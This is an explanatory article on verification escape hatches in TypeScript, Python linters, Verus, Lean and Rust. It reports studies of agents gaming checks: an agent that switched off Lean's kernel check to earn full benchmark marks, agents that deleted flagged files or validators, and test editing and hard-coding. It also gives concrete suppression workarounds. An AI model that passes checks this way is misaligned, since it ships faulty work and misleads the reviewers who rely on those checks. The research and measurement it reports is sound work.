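# How AI coding and proof agents use verification escape hatches to pass checks

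## What a passing check guarantees and what an escape hatch removes

A checker accepts or rejects code, or a mathematical proof, by fixed rules. Type checkers read a program before it runs and confirm that every operation receives the kind of value it accepts. Linters search a program for patterns that a project forbids or that are often bugs. A program verifier takes a specification, which is a formal statement of what the program must do, and tries to prove that the program meets it on every possible input. Proof assistants such as Lean check formal proofs of theorems, and a small core program called the kernel does the final check on every finished proof.

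All of these tools have escape hatches, which are documented constructs or settings that make a checker accept something it has not checked. A comment can switch off a lint rule for the next line. In Lean, the word `sorry` stands in for a missing proof. Programmers used escape hatches long before AI wrote code, often for good reasons.

A coding agent is a language model with access to tools. *Fixed or Deleted?* (Wynter, 2026) describes how an agent can read a repository, edit files, run commands and commit the result with little supervision. The agent works in a loop with a checker, editing and rechecking until the errors stop or the budget runs out. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) describes a setup that runs a linter after each edit to a Python file and adds the findings to the model's next input, so that the model can fix them before it uses a turn on the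 tests. Strelbytska, Mészáros and colleagues (2026), in *TLA-Verus*, gave models up to ten tries at each proof and, after every failure, returned the error output of Verus, a program verifier for Rust.

The same result often serves as a gate, which lets work through only if the checks pass. Continuous integration, which runs a project's checks on each proposed change, is a gate, and so is a benchmark's grading script. An agent told to pass the gate can repair the code or use an escape hatch, and the gate lets the work through in both cases.

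### Obligations and exemptions

In a simple model, a checker derives a set of obligations, O, from the code and any specification. Each obligation is something the checker must establish before it accepts the work, such as that an argument is a number, that an index stays inside the array, or that a proof step follows from earlier ones. An escape hatch removes a subset, E. A pass then means that every obligation in O outside E holds, but it gives no information about the obligations in E.

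Suppose a program gives rise to 400 obligations and twelve of them fail. One agent repairs all twelve. Another repairs nine and suppresses the other three. The checker reports zero errors in both cases, but it has proved 400 obligations in the first and only 397 in the second. The three unproved obligations had all failed when the checker last examined them, so unless those failures were false alarms, the program still has three faults that the error report no longer lists.

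*An Empirical Study of Suppressed Static Analysis Warnings* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines a linter warning as a triple of file, line and kind of problem, and a suppression, an escape hatch that silences warnings, as a triple of the same form. A suppression hides a warning when all three entries match, or when the warning falls inside a wider stretch of code that the suppression covers. The number of suppressions in a program is a poor guide to how many warnings are hidden. Of the 1,873 suppressions the study examined in ten open-source Python projects, 50.8% hid nothing, while some hid many warnings, up to 24. Suppressed code must still meet some requirements. ESLint, a widely used JavaScript linter, parses the whole file even when a comment disables its rules, so the exempt code must at least be valid JavaScript.

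Silencing one lint rule doesn't affect the other obligations. In type checkers, verifiers and proof assistants, a hatch can do more damage because the tool assumes the unchecked claim is true and relies on it in later checks. If a programmer casts a value to a date, the type checker treats it as a date in every later check. A pass then guarantees the rest only if the claim is true, and a sufficiently bad claim makes that guarantee worthless. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a verifier that has accepted the assumption `false` can prove every later obligation on the same path. Strelbytska and colleagues note that Verus still reports its count of verified items and zero errors in such a case, even though the proof assumes the program's correctness. E formally has one member here, but in effect it can contain every obligation that comes after the assumption.

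The trusted base is everything that must be correct for a passing check to be reliable. It always includes the checker's code, the machine, and every claim that came in through a hatch. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026), a system that audits benchmark runs for cheating, includes the evaluation host in its trusted base. It also relies on the operating system and the software that isolates the agent to enforce the reported controls. Each hatch that removes an obligation adds an item to the trusted base, and anyone relying on the pass needs another reason to trust that item.

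### Reach and visibility

Escape hatches differ in how much of O they can remove. Sorting them by that amount also roughly sorts them by how easily a reviewer can see what they do.

| Reach | Example | What leaves the check | What a reviewer sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| One expression | A type cast | A claim about one value, on which later code may rely | A word or a symbol inside a line of code |
| One line | A comment that disables a lint rule | The named rules on that line | The comment, beside the code it covers |
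| One function | A Verus marker for a trusted function body | Whatever the body should have established | One line above the function |
| One file | A comment at the top | The named rules throughout, including in code that arrives later | One line, possibly far from the code it affects |
| Whole project | A rule switched off in a configuration file | That rule across the directory tree | A change to a settings file, and nothing in the source code |
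| The checker itself | A debugging option that skips Lean's kernel | The final check on the affected proofs | An option whose meaning only a specialist may know |

Human developers mostly use suppressions from the middle of this range. In *Quieting the Static*, Liargkovas, Panourgia and Spinellis (2023) collected suppressions for FindBugs and SpotBugs, two related bug finders for Java. Among 8,298 entries in configuration files, 41% covered a single class and 35% a single method, while 1,002 applied to a whole project. The researchers had expected broad suppressions to be more common.

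File-level comments are harder to review than their size suggests, because E can grow after they are written. Hu and colleagues traced one on line 15 of a test file that at first hid three warnings. Later edits added 56 more, all between lines 279 and 1,680. Among the newly hidden warnings in their study, 46 were within ten lines of the comment that hid them and 969 were more than a hundred lines away. If an agent adds faulty code to such a file, the existing comment can hide the resulting warnings. The agent's change then contains no escape hatch, so a reviewer who reads only the changed lines won't see one.

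Reviewers can catch even a visible escape hatch only if they read the line it is on. In a survey of about 200 developers, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that 56% inspect the changed lines when they review an agent's code. But 55% find large or multi-file changes difficult to review, and 69% agree that line-by-line review cannot keep up with what agents produce. An escape hatch that is only a three-word comment therefore has a fair chance of going unnoticed in a forty-file change.

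The last row of the table is the most serious because a single setting can void the guarantee that all the other checks depend on. Zheng and colleagues describe a case from Terminal-Bench 3, a benchmark for agents that work at a command line, in which an agent had to prove a theorem in Lean. The agent edited the proof source, turned on a debugging option that skips the kernel check, and supplied a term of the wrong type as its proof. The grader, which was isolated from the agent, applied the submitted patch, rebuilt the project from scratch and awarded full marks. Isolation did not help because the work the agent was allowed to submit included the checker's configuration.

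### Why checkers have hatches

Most checkers would be close to unusable without escape hatches, and the first reason is false alarms. *Unsafe Rust*, a chapter of the Rust language's official book, explains that when a compiler doesn't have enough information to tell whether code is valid, it is better to reject some valid programs than to accept some invalid ones. A more sophisticated compiler would reject fewer valid programs, but it would still reject some. Rice's theorem (1953) shows that no algorithm can correctly decide, for all programs, any non-trivial question about what they do.

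The share of suppressions that respond to false alarms depends on how a study defines a false alarm. Hu and colleagues put it at 34.4%, and Liargkovas and colleagues at about 5%. Much of the gap is probably because Liargkovas and colleagues separately count warnings where the tool matched its pattern correctly but relied on an assumption that did not hold for the code. Those warnings account for another 40% of their configuration sample and 34% of their sample of in-code annotations. In both studies, a good part of human suppressions responded to a checker that was wrong or unhelpful.

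Escape hatches also exist for reasons other than errors in the tool. In 6.1% of the cases that Hu and colleagues classified, the warning was correct but concerned third-party code that the developers could not easily change. ESLint's *Bulk Suppressions* feature helps old projects adopt a new rule by silencing all existing violations at once and enforcing the rule on new code, so that the team can work through the backlog at its own pace. In a long proof, a placeholder lets the author confirm that the main argument follows from its lemmas before proving them. A verifier also has to assume some facts that no proof about a program can establish, such as that a device behaves as its manual describes. Strelbytska and colleagues say that hatches in verifiers exist to describe hardware, libraries and the environment.

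### Justified, careless and purpose-defeating use

*Justified* use comes with disclosure. *AgenticTyper* (2026) describes a system in which agents add types to old JavaScript projects. When a type error cannot be fixed without changing the program's behaviour, the agents insert a suppression comment. The comment marks the error for human review if it points to a real bug, or gives a neutral explanation if the code is valid but the type system cannot express it. After each edit, the system compares the resulting JavaScript with the original and alerts the agent to any change in what will run. E is not empty here, but the comments let a person find out what is in it and why.

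Using an escape hatch is *careless* when the author bypasses a warning or error without finding out whether it was right. People often do this. In the annotations that Liargkovas and colleagues sampled, 28% silenced a correct warning that would have been easy to fix. Agents appear to do it more, at least in TypeScript. *Mining Type Constructs Using Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (Lee, Ul Hassan and Hindle, 2026) found that agents added the catch-all type `any` about nine times as often as humans.

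The *purpose-defeating* use of an escape hatch matters most for agents instructed to pass a check. The agent uses the hatch to exempt from checking exactly what it was asked to establish, for example by assuming a lemma it was asked to prove.

The construct alone does not show which of these has happened. For example, Verus has a marker that makes the verifier accept a function's promised result without checking its body. Using it may be the only honest option for a thin wrapper around a device driver, but using it on the function the agent was assigned to prove correct leaves the whole assignment undone. A written reason helps a reviewer, but an agent can write a plausible one in either case.

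Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, offer a stricter test for auditing benchmark runs that passed. They call a pass unearned if it does not reflect the capability the task was meant to measure. They call it a violation if there is also direct evidence of a concrete bypass or misrepresentation, a knowing choice to pursue it, and an actual or intended effect on the grade. The test also works well for escape hatches. A careless cast that happens to get broken code through a gate gives an unearned pass, while the disabled kernel check looks like a violation. The line is still hard to draw in practice. Two of the researchers independently sorted 39 runs into legitimate, unearned and violation, using the full record of the agent's actions, and they agreed on 31.

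### Reward hacking and the other ways to pass

Reward hacking means earning a high measured score without doing the intended task. The Qwen Team argues in *The Verification Horizon* (2026) that this is possible because every verifier is only a proxy for what people want. The team treats reward hacking as a special case of the false positive, a wrong solution that passes. Ordinary false positives happen because the tests are weak, but in reward hacking the agent actively exploits the weakness.

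Researchers define a breach differently. Luo and colleagues judge only runs that passed, and they require evidence of intent. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) counts changing or deleting a test's assertions as a breach whatever the outcome, but does not count merely reading the test files. Rates based on such different definitions are not comparable.

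An escape hatch is one of several ways to hack a score. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) presents a benchmark built around two others, editing the test files and hard-coding the test cases. In the obligation model, an escape hatch leaves O unchanged but exempts part of it from the check, while deleting a test makes O smaller. Hard-coding the expected outputs satisfies every obligation in O without solving the problem, which is possible because a finite list of examples never fully specifies the intended behaviour.

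An agent can also pass a check by deleting the flagged code, because deleted code creates no obligations. Wynter, whose company sells the checker in her study, gave agents pull requests (proposed changes to a project) with planted defects, along with the checker's findings. With no safeguard against deletion, a mid-sized model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, cleared the defects but removed or emptied a newly added file in 29 of 125 runs. A gate that tests only whether the defect is gone would have accepted all 29. When the checker also reported deleted files, the number of such runs fell to 2.

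A reviewer can find an escape hatch by searching for its documented name, and a deleted test or file by comparing the code with its earlier version. A hard-coded answer can be harder to spot because it can look like any other line of code.

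## Type and lint suppressions in application code

Most application code is never checked by a program verifier or a proof assistant. An agent working on it usually has to pass a type checker and a linter, and both have escape hatches short enough to fit within a line of code. The best language for studying them is TypeScript, which adds types to JavaScript. Lee and colleagues cite a 2025 survey of 31,771 people in which 43.6% named TypeScript as one of their main languages. Its compiler checks the types and then removes them to produce ordinary JavaScript, so they are not enforced when the program runs.

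### TypeScript's escape hatches

TypeScript does not type-check a value of type `any`. *Everyday Types*, a chapter of the official TypeScript handbook, explains that code may read any property of such a value, call it like a function, or assign it to a variable of another type. Whatever the code reads from it is also `any`. If `config` is `any`, then so is `config.server.port`, and a function that requires a number will accept it even when it holds text. In the obligation model, `any` removes every obligation about the value and everything obtained from it until a later line gives the result a concrete type, which the compiler accepts without checking.

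A value can also have type `any` without anyone writing the keyword. When the code states no type and the compiler can't infer one, the compiler typically falls back to `any`, unless the project has turned on a setting that makes this an error. Some library functions also return `any`. TypeScript's *Any*, an official example page, parses an empty object with `JSON.parse` and then reads `x.y.z` from the result, which type-checks but crashes at runtime. Counting new `any` keywords in a change therefore misses some unchecked values.

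A type assertion, `value as T`, makes the compiler treat one expression as type `T`. Programmers often call it a cast, but in Java or C#, a wrong cast between object types fails when the program runs. TypeScript removes assertions during compilation, so nothing checks them when the program runs. The TypeScript handbook's example of a good use is a web page element that the compiler can identify only as some HTML element but the programmer knows is a canvas. The compiler allows an assertion only if `T` is a more specific or less specific version of the expression's existing type, so it rejects `"hello" as number`.

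The error message for that rejection includes a workaround, which is to convert the expression to `unknown` first if the conversion was intentional. Every value fits the type `unknown`, so `"hello" as unknown as number` is two legal steps, one to a less specific type and one to a more specific type. The compiler then treats the string as a number. An agent that reads error messages and tries again will find this workaround in the error it is trying to clear.

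An exclamation mark after an expression is a one-character assertion. It removes `null` and `undefined`, JavaScript's two markers for a missing value, from the expression's type, and it also does nothing at run time. Reviewers can easily overlook it, partly because an exclamation mark before an expression means "not" in JavaScript.

Comments work differently from assertions. `// @ts-ignore` leaves the types alone and hides the complaint. According to TypeScript's release notes for version 2.6, it suppresses all errors that originate on the next line, and it suppresses only the reporting. The compiler still works out types for that line and uses them later, so a false claim can get into later checks this way as well:

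```ts
// @ts-ignore
const port: number = "8080";
const next = port + 1;
```

The compiler treats `port` as a number because the declaration gives it that type, so it reports no error on the last line. When the program runs, `next` is the string "80801".

`// @ts-expect-error` hides errors in the same way as `@ts-ignore`, but the compiler reports an error if the next line has none to hide. Hu and colleagues found that about half of the Python suppressions they studied hid nothing, and the newer comment prevents this kind of clutter. Microsoft's *Announcing TypeScript 3.9* (2020) recommends it when a fix is coming soon or when a team wants to clear out its suppressions. The same announcement allows `@ts-ignore` for upgrades in which a line fails under one compiler version and passes under another, and for people who don't have time to decide between the two. Both comments are equally effective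 at getting code past the type check, and neither lets the programmer specify which error to hide.

Projects can ban these comments with a linter. Biome's *noTsIgnore* rule warns about `@ts-ignore` because it makes it impossible to know when the underlying bug is fixed, and recommends `@ts-expect-error` instead. But comments can suppress lint rules too. bobbyhadz's tutorial *Disable type checking for a File or a Line in TypeScript* uses one comment to disable the ban for a single line, then adds `@ts-ignore`, so that an expression dividing text by zero passes both the linter and the type checker.

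### A customer without an email address

Suppose a shop's customer records have an optional email address, as the question mark in the first line below shows. An agent has to write a function that returns the address in lower case.

```ts
type Customer = { name: string; email?: string };

function mailKey(c: Customer): string {
  return c.email.toLowerCase();
}
```

The compiler rejects this because `c.email` is possibly `undefined`, but only when strict null checking is on. Each project used to choose whether to enable it, but Microsoft's *Announcing TypeScript 7.0* (2026) lists strict mode among the new defaults, so agents should now meet this kind of error more often.

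An honest repair has to deal with the customer who has no address:

```ts
function mailKey(c: Customer): string | undefined {
  return c.email?.toLowerCase();
}
```

The `?.` operator reads the property only if the object is not `null` or `undefined`, and otherwise returns `undefined`. The function's return type now includes `undefined`, so the compiler rejects every caller that passes the result to code requiring a string. Each of those callers needs to handle a missing address. The one-line repair can therefore produce several new errors elsewhere, which the agent has to resolve before the check passes.

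All four of these alternatives give zero errors immediately:

```ts
return (c.email as string).toLowerCase();

return c.email!.toLowerCase();

return (c.email as any).toLowerCase();

// @ts-ignore
return c.email.toLowerCase();
```

All four compile to the same JavaScript as the line the compiler rejected, apart from the comment, so the agent has silenced the error without changing what the program does. When the shop calls `mailKey({ name: "Ada" })`, the program stops with `TypeError: Cannot read properties of undefined (reading 'toLowerCase')`, the failure the compiler had warned about.

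A crash is the better outcome, because somebody will see it. Suppose the agent builds an index of customers by address instead:

```ts
const byEmail = new Map<string, Customer>();
for (const c of customers) {
  byEmail.set(c.email as string, c);
}
```

JavaScript accepts `undefined` as a key, so every customer without an address goes into the same slot and overwrites the one before, and the program reports no error. Tests will catch this only if they include at least two customers without an address, and an agent that assumed every customer has an address is unlikely to write such a test.

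The assertion could still be correct if, for example, the sign-up form has required an address for years and the question mark that makes the field optional is a leftover. In that case it would be better to delete the question mark, because the compiler would then check every place in the project that creates a customer. The assertion relies on the same assumption about the data, but nothing checks it.

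### Python and the linters

Python's interpreter ignores type annotations, so a separate program such as mypy checks them. The comment `# type: ignore` hides type errors on its line. Adding an error code in square brackets limits it to errors of that kind, while putting the comment on its own line at the very top of a file hides all type errors in the file. Mypy has an option to report ignore comments that are no longer needed, roughly as `@ts-expect-error` does.

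Python's `cast(int, x)` returns `x` unchanged at run time, but the type checker treats the result as an `int`. TypeScript only allows type assertions to a more or less specific type. Mypy has no such rule, so it accepts `cast(int, "hello")` without the intermediate assertion to `unknown` that TypeScript would require.

`# noqa` suppresses warnings from Python linters such as Flake8 and Ruff. It doesn't affect the type checker, and `# type: ignore` doesn't affect the linter, so a line that breaks rules in both tools needs both comments. *CodeCureAgent* (Joos, Bouzenia and Pradel, 2025) describes the two ways that SonarQube, a widely used code analyser, lets developers suppress warnings in Java: the comment `//NOSONAR` and an annotation on a method or class.

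| Comment or annotation | Code it covers | Complaints it hides |
|---|---|---|
| `// @ts-ignore` | The next line | All type errors |
| `# type: ignore` | Its own line, or the whole file from the top | All type errors, or only the listed kinds |
| `# noqa` | Its own line | All lint rules, or only the listed ones |
| `// eslint-disable-next-line` | The next line | All lint rules, or only the listed ones |
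| `/* eslint-disable */` | Everything down to a matching `eslint-enable`, or to the end of the file | All lint rules, or only the listed ones |
| `//NOSONAR` | Its own line | All SonarQube warnings |
| `@SuppressWarnings` with a rule number | The method or class below it | The named rule |

In SonarQube, a `//NOSONAR` comment suppresses every rule on its line, so a comment meant to silence a naming complaint can also hide a security warning that appears there later. SonarQube's suppression annotation names the rule it silences, but on a class it also covers any code added to that class later.

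Some Python suppressions exist only because type checkers disagree. In the 2025 essay *In Support Of Shitty Types*, a programmer complains that Python's type checkers differ on how type checking should work, and that models struggled to resolve errors from any checker other than mypy. A line that satisfies one checker can fail under another, and an ignore comment may then be the easiest way to pass both. The essay reports one person's experience with the models of that time.

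### How much more often agents write `any`

The ninefold figure for agents' use of `any` comes from Lee and colleagues, who filtered AIDev, a public dataset of pull requests by agents and humans, in two steps. Text-matching rules first selected pull requests that changed TypeScript files and either altered type-related code or mentioned types. This cut the agent pull requests from 33,596 to 1,083 and the human ones from 5,080 to 655. One instance of GPT-4o then classified the remaining pull requests and another checked the classifications, which left 545 by agents and 269 by humans. On a hand-labelled sample of 50, the text rules found 85% of the relevant pull requests and the models made no errors on those the rules selected, though 50 is a small sample for a claim of perfect accuracy.

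Agents added `any` 2.16 times per pull request on average, and humans 0.24 times. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁷), but the effect size is more modest. Cohen's d, which divides the gap between two averages by the typical spread of the individual values, is 0.32, and researchers usually describe 0.2 as small and 0.5 as medium. A gap of 1.92 and a d of 0.32 imply a spread of about 6, almost three times the agents' average. Because counts can't go below zero, a spread that wide means the distribution is very lopsided. Most agent pull requests probably added few or no `any` types, while a small number added a great many. The typical agent pull request may therefore be much more like the typical human one than the ninefold difference in averages suggests.

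The agents also differed from one another. Cursor added 2.46 `any` types for each one it removed, and OpenAI Codex added 2.34. Devin added the most in total, which Lee and colleagues attribute to its larger number of pull requests. GitHub Copilot removed more than it added, so the habit isn't common to all coding agents.

The study describes no adjustment for the size of the change. This is a serious problem because a pull request with 800 new lines will contain more of almost everything than one with 40. The results suggest that size matters, since agents used more of every advanced type construct counted, including the sound ones. Their pull requests contained an average of 5.5 to 6.7 different constructs, depending on the agent, compared with 2.7 for humans. Bigger changes could produce this pattern, but so could a preference for elaborate types. For size to explain the whole gap in `any`,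 the agents' pull requests would need about nine times as much typed code. That would be a very large difference, so size probably explains only part of the gap. A rate per hundred changed lines would show how much.

The tasks may differ too. Lee and colleagues raise this possibility when they discuss acceptance rates, and it applies equally to the counts. People might give agents more of the tedious work of adding types to old code, where human programmers also commonly use a temporary `any`. Because of the filter, the result also describes only type-related changes, which were under 2% of the agent pull requests in the starting set.

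The study also doesn't show how often agents suppress compiler errors outright, because it doesn't discuss `@ts-ignore`. It found that agents used `any`, type assertions and non-null assertions (`!`) more than humans did. The researchers conclude that agents prioritize successful compilation over sound types. That may well be right, but the counts could also come from agents that had to work with badly typed libraries and had no better option.

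In their most quoted result, maintainers accepted 45.8% of the agents' pull requests and 25.3% of the humans'. This is poor evidence that reviewers prefer or overlook agents' type shortcuts, such as the extra `any` types, because the gap mostly reflects how many human pull requests were still waiting for a decision. Maintainers rejected 42.6% of the agents' pull requests and 2.6% of the humans', which leaves about 12% of the agents' and 72% of the humans' undecided. Among pull requests that did get a decision, maintainers accepted roughly 52% from agents and 91% from humans.

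### Repair or removal

Public pull requests show what agents submitted, but not what they would have done with a different instruction or checker. Wynter's experiment holds the task fixed. She planted 31 defects in 25 pull requests across ten open-source projects in C++, Rust, Python, TypeScript and Java. Most of the defects broke rules that can't be inferred from the code, such as a ban on console output in one layer of the program or a requirement that every new command have a test. Five other pull requests had no defects.

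Three models of different sizes worked on each pull request in Claude Code, a coding agent. In one condition, the agent was told only to review the change and fix any problems. In another, it received findings from CodeAssure, the commercial checker, which gave the location of each violation and the goal of the repair but no patch. The third condition was the same as the second, but with the checker's reporting of deleted files turned off. Each model made five attempts per pull request in each condition, so each table cell covers 125 runs on defective code.

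| Condition | Haiku 4.5 (small) | Sonnet 5.5 (medium) | Fable 5.1 (large) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No findings | 32 repaired, 13 removed | 57 repaired, 31 removed | 56 repaired, 44 removed |
| Findings, deletions not reported | 67 repaired, 19 removed | 87 repaired, 29 removed | 106 repaired, 17 removed |
| Findings, deletions reported | 86 repaired, 7 removed | 113 repaired, 2 removed | 116 repaired, 0 removed |

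A run counts as repaired here only if the defect is gone, the code compiles and the feature is still there. It counts as removed if the defect is gone because the agent deleted or emptied a file that the pull request had added, or undid a renaming that was the point of the change. In the remaining runs, the defect survived, or the attempted repair left code that didn't compile or no longer had the feature.

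When agents saw the violations but no check reported deletions, they repaired the code in 260 of 375 runs and removed the offending part in 65. When deletions were reported, they repaired it in 315 runs and removed the offending part in 9. The total number of runs in which the defect disappeared barely changed, so the extra check mostly converted removals into repairs. It also raised the cost per change by between 13% and 42%, because agents needed more second attempts. The improvement in repairs is statistically solid for the small and medium models. For the large model, it rests on a few pull requests, and some of that model's rewrites in one project did not compile.

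Without findings, the largest model removed the feature most often, in 44 of 125 runs. Wynter suggests that a more capable agent may be more willing to take drastic action, but did not test this. The instruction to fix any problems the pull request introduces may also have contributed, since deleting a new file literally satisfies it.

The deletion check did not prevent agents from removing code in other ways. In 21 Python runs across all conditions, the agent kept the file but deleted a validator (code that checks incoming data) because the validator contained the forbidden import. The deletion check was on in eight of these runs. In another run, the small model emptied a file instead of deleting it, which the check also did not cover.

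The study doesn't measure suppression comments. Runs were scored on whether the planted defect remained in the final code, regardless of the checker's report, so a comment that merely silenced a finding would have counted as a failure. The defect survived in 16 runs despite findings from the full checker, and the paper attributes none of these failures to a suppression. Ten runs lacked a required test, four fixed only one of several broken calls, and two left a forbidden dependency in place. But the agents may not have been able to suppress findings, since the project's rule files were read-only and the paper doesn't mention any comment that would have silenced CodeAssure. The results therefore don't show that agents prefer deletion to suppression.

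The four runs with broken calls show a different risk. One pull request had added a required parameter to a function but left four calls without it, and the checker reported only one of them to the agent. Given that finding, the small model fixed only the reported call in four of five runs, although it had fixed the whole defect every time it worked without findings. It broke no rule and used no escape hatch, but it treated the checker's list as complete, as an agent whose only goal is an empty report will tend to do.

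### A system that suppresses by design

Suppressing a warning can be the correct response for an agent. CodeCureAgent, built by Joos and colleagues, suppresses SonarQube warnings that it classifies as false and repairs the code for those it classifies as valid. The researchers' motivating case is a Java class with a private field that no visible code uses. SonarQube recommends deleting the field, but the Lombok library generates code that uses it, so deletion would break the program. SonarQube later added an exception for this case, but until then suppression was the right response.

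The first of two agents classifies the warning. It can read the rule's documentation, look at the surrounding code and search the project for uses of the method or field. It then considers whether the warning is correct for this code, whether the developer may have broken the rule on purpose, and whether a fix is possible without breaking anything. It answers each question yes or no, explains the answer from what it has found, and then gives a final verdict. The second agent acts on that verdict by writing either a repair or a suppression. It is instructed to prefer `//NOSONAR` to the wider annotation.

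These questions cover both false alarms and correct warnings about code that is deliberate or risky to change. In one example, SonarQube flagged a method that passed two version numbers in reverse order. The agent looked up the callers, found that the method computes "newer is greater" by calling "newer is lower" with the arguments swapped, and added a comment that the inversion was intentional. A good human reviewer would probably have done the same.

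Joos and colleagues ran the system, using GPT-4.1 mini, on 1,000 warnings from 106 Java projects. It judged 696 warnings valid and 304 false. One of the researchers then inspected 291 cases by hand, one for each rule in the dataset. The system was right about 186 of the 191 warnings it had called valid, but 19 of the 100 it had called false and suppressed were real problems. Those 19 made up about 9% of the 205 valid warnings in the sample. Most mistakes occurred because the model contradicted evidence it had already collected or because the rules were poorly documented. The sample gives every rule equal weight, whereas a few common rules produce most of the warnings on an ordinary project, so the error rate there could be higher or lower.

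Every proposed change also had to pass three checks. The project had to build, the warning had to disappear without new ones, and the tests had to pass. These checks help catch bad repairs. Without them, the system would have let through 249 bad changes among the 1,000. But they do little to catch wrong suppressions, because a comment doesn't stop a program from building or change what its tests do, and it makes the warning disappear by definition. The system got 303 of its 304 suppressions through, compared with 95.6% of its repairs. The main safeguard against a wrong suppression is therefore the classifier's judgement, which was wrong about one time in five.

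That error rate is for a small model from April 2025, and current models would probably do better. The design is still more careful than an ordinary agent loop, because the system has to argue that a warning is a false positive before suppressing it. An agent told only to make the linter pass doesn't have to do this.

### How long lint issues stay

A bad line that passes the checks may still be fixed later. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) tracked 302,600 commits (saved sets of changes) with an explicit sign of AI authorship, such as a coding assistant's email address. They ran ESLint, Pylint and a security scanner on each changed file before and after the commit, and counted an issue as new if it was on a line the commit had changed. About 9% of the commits introduced at least one issue, and together they introduced 484,366.

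Most of the issues were matters of tidiness. Unused variables and arguments were common, but the most frequent issue, with 41,374 cases, was Python code that catches every possible error instead of only those it can handle. In its worst form, `except: pass`, the program discards the error and carries on. This is a kind of run-time suppression that needs no type-checker or linter comment. The researchers ran no type checker, so they have no figures for type errors. The closest figure is 23,856 uses of undefined variables or names, which made up over four fifths of the issues they classed as correctness problems.

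Of the 464,900 issues that Liu and colleagues could trace, 22.7% were still in the latest version of the project. This share showed no clear trend with age. It was 21.3% for issues less than three months old, 19.4% and 28.2% for the two age groups in between, and 22.8% for issues older than nine months. If maintainers were steadily working through the backlog, the oldest issues should have the lowest share. People seem instead to fix an issue soon or not at all, though the older and newer commits come from different mixes of projects and tools. One maintainer removed an unused variable the day after it was added, in a commit that mentioned a linting error, while an undefined name in a Python project lasted 42 days.

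The study has no human baseline, because commits without an AI label may still have involved AI help. The 22.7% survival rate is therefore not evidence that issues introduced by AI last longer than those introduced by people. The tracking is also imperfect. In a hand-checked sample of 99 issues, it correctly identified whether an issue had survived about 85% of the time.

Not all of the other 77% were repaired. Liu and colleagues count an issue as resolved if someone deleted or rewrote the file, and they warn that this may not have been a deliberate fix. Suppressions could also make the count less accurate. ESLint and Pylint don't report suppressed issues by default, and the paper doesn't mention changing this setting. If the researchers kept it, they never counted issues that an agent suppressed while writing the code, and they counted issues that somebody suppressed later as resolved.

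## Unsafe blocks in Rust

Rust's compiler checks how code uses memory before the program runs, and the main escape hatch from those checks is the `unsafe` block. Incorrect code inside one can let a program read or overwrite memory that belongs to something else, which is a common source of security holes. A wrong type assertion in TypeScript can crash a program or corrupt its data, but the JavaScript engine, which has no equivalent in Rust, still protects the program's memory.

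### What the compiler proves

In ordinary Rust, which programmers call safe Rust, every value has one owner, and the program frees the value's memory when the owner goes out of scope. Other code can borrow the value through a reference. A part of the compiler called the borrow checker makes sure that no reference outlives its value, and that while one reference can change a value, nothing else can use it. These rules prevent a program from using memory it has already freed, or freeing it twice. They are also why the compiler rejects this code:

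```rust
let mut v = vec![1, 2, 3];
let first = &v[0];
v.push(4);
println!("{first}");
```

If the list has no spare room, `push` moves it to a larger piece of memory and frees the old one, so `first` would point to freed memory. An agent that only wants to clear the error can switch to a raw pointer, which the borrow checker doesn't track:

```rust
let first = &v[0] as *const i32;
v.push(4);
println!("{}", unsafe { *first });
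```

This code compiles, but its last line reads freed memory. If the list had spare room, its contents would not move and a test would probably pass. The safe fix, `let first = v[0];`, is shorter and copies the number before the list changes.

Rust's official book lists five operations that need the `unsafe` keyword. For each one, the programmer has to establish something that the compiler can't.

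| Operation | What the programmer must establish |
|---|---|
| Follow a raw pointer | It points to a live value of the right type |
| Call an unsafe function | The function's documented conditions hold |
| Use a global variable that can change | No other thread is changing it at the same time |
| Read a field of a union, which stores different types in the same memory | The memory currently holds a valid value of that field's type |
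| Implement an unsafe trait, which is a set of promises about a type | The type keeps those promises |

All the other checks stay on inside an `unsafe` block. The compiler still checks types, the borrow checker still tracks ordinary references, and ordinary array indexing still stops the program if the index is out of range. Wrapping the first example in `unsafe` would therefore achieve nothing.

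The guidelines for Fuchsia, a Google operating system, require a comment on every use of `unsafe` that explains its assumptions. They also recommend putting the unsafe code inside a safe function where possible. A reviewer would expect something like this:

```rust
fn middle(bytes: &[u8]) -> Option<u8> {
    if bytes.is_empty() {
        return None;
    }
    let i = bytes.len() / 2;
    // SAFETY: `bytes` is not empty, so len / 2 is less than len.
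    Some(unsafe { *bytes.get_unchecked(i) })
}
```

The function is *sound*, meaning that no caller who writes only safe code can make it cause undefined behaviour. Undefined behaviour is anything the compiler assumes will never happen, and if it happens, the program may do anything. If somebody deletes the check for an empty slice, the function still compiles, but an empty input makes it read memory outside the slice. The `unsafe` line hasn't changed, so a reviewer who looks only for new unsafe blocks will miss the fault. The Rust Foundation's *Unsafe Rust in the Wild* counts isolation as a safeguard because it makes clear which code probably caused a problem. The unsafe block is a good place to start looking, but the line that needs fixing may be outside it.

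Experts get these arguments wrong too. *Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library* (Bae, 2026) describes how Microsoft's FORGE Lab used an AI scanner to find memory bugs in Rust's own standard library, some of which a program written entirely in safe Rust could trigger. The unsafe code relied on mistaken assumptions that other code would not stop with an error, that user-supplied code was correct, or that the underlying system would work as expected.

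A project can also ban unsafe blocks. The line `#![forbid(unsafe_code)]` at the top of a crate, Rust's unit of compilation, makes the compiler reject any unsafe block in that crate. `deny` does the same, but an `allow` on a single function can override `deny` and not `forbid`. Neither setting covers the other crates that the program uses. Chromium, the browser project behind Chrome, makes developers opt in to unsafe code with a flag on each build target. An agent can get around either rule if it can edit the file that contains it.

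### The Bun port

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside the browser. Until 2026, it was written mostly in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes porting 535,496 lines of Zig to Rust in 11 days with a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. Up to 64 instances of Claude worked at once, and the port cost about $165,000 at public prices. Sumner's account is not independent, because he works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and has owned Bun since December 2025.

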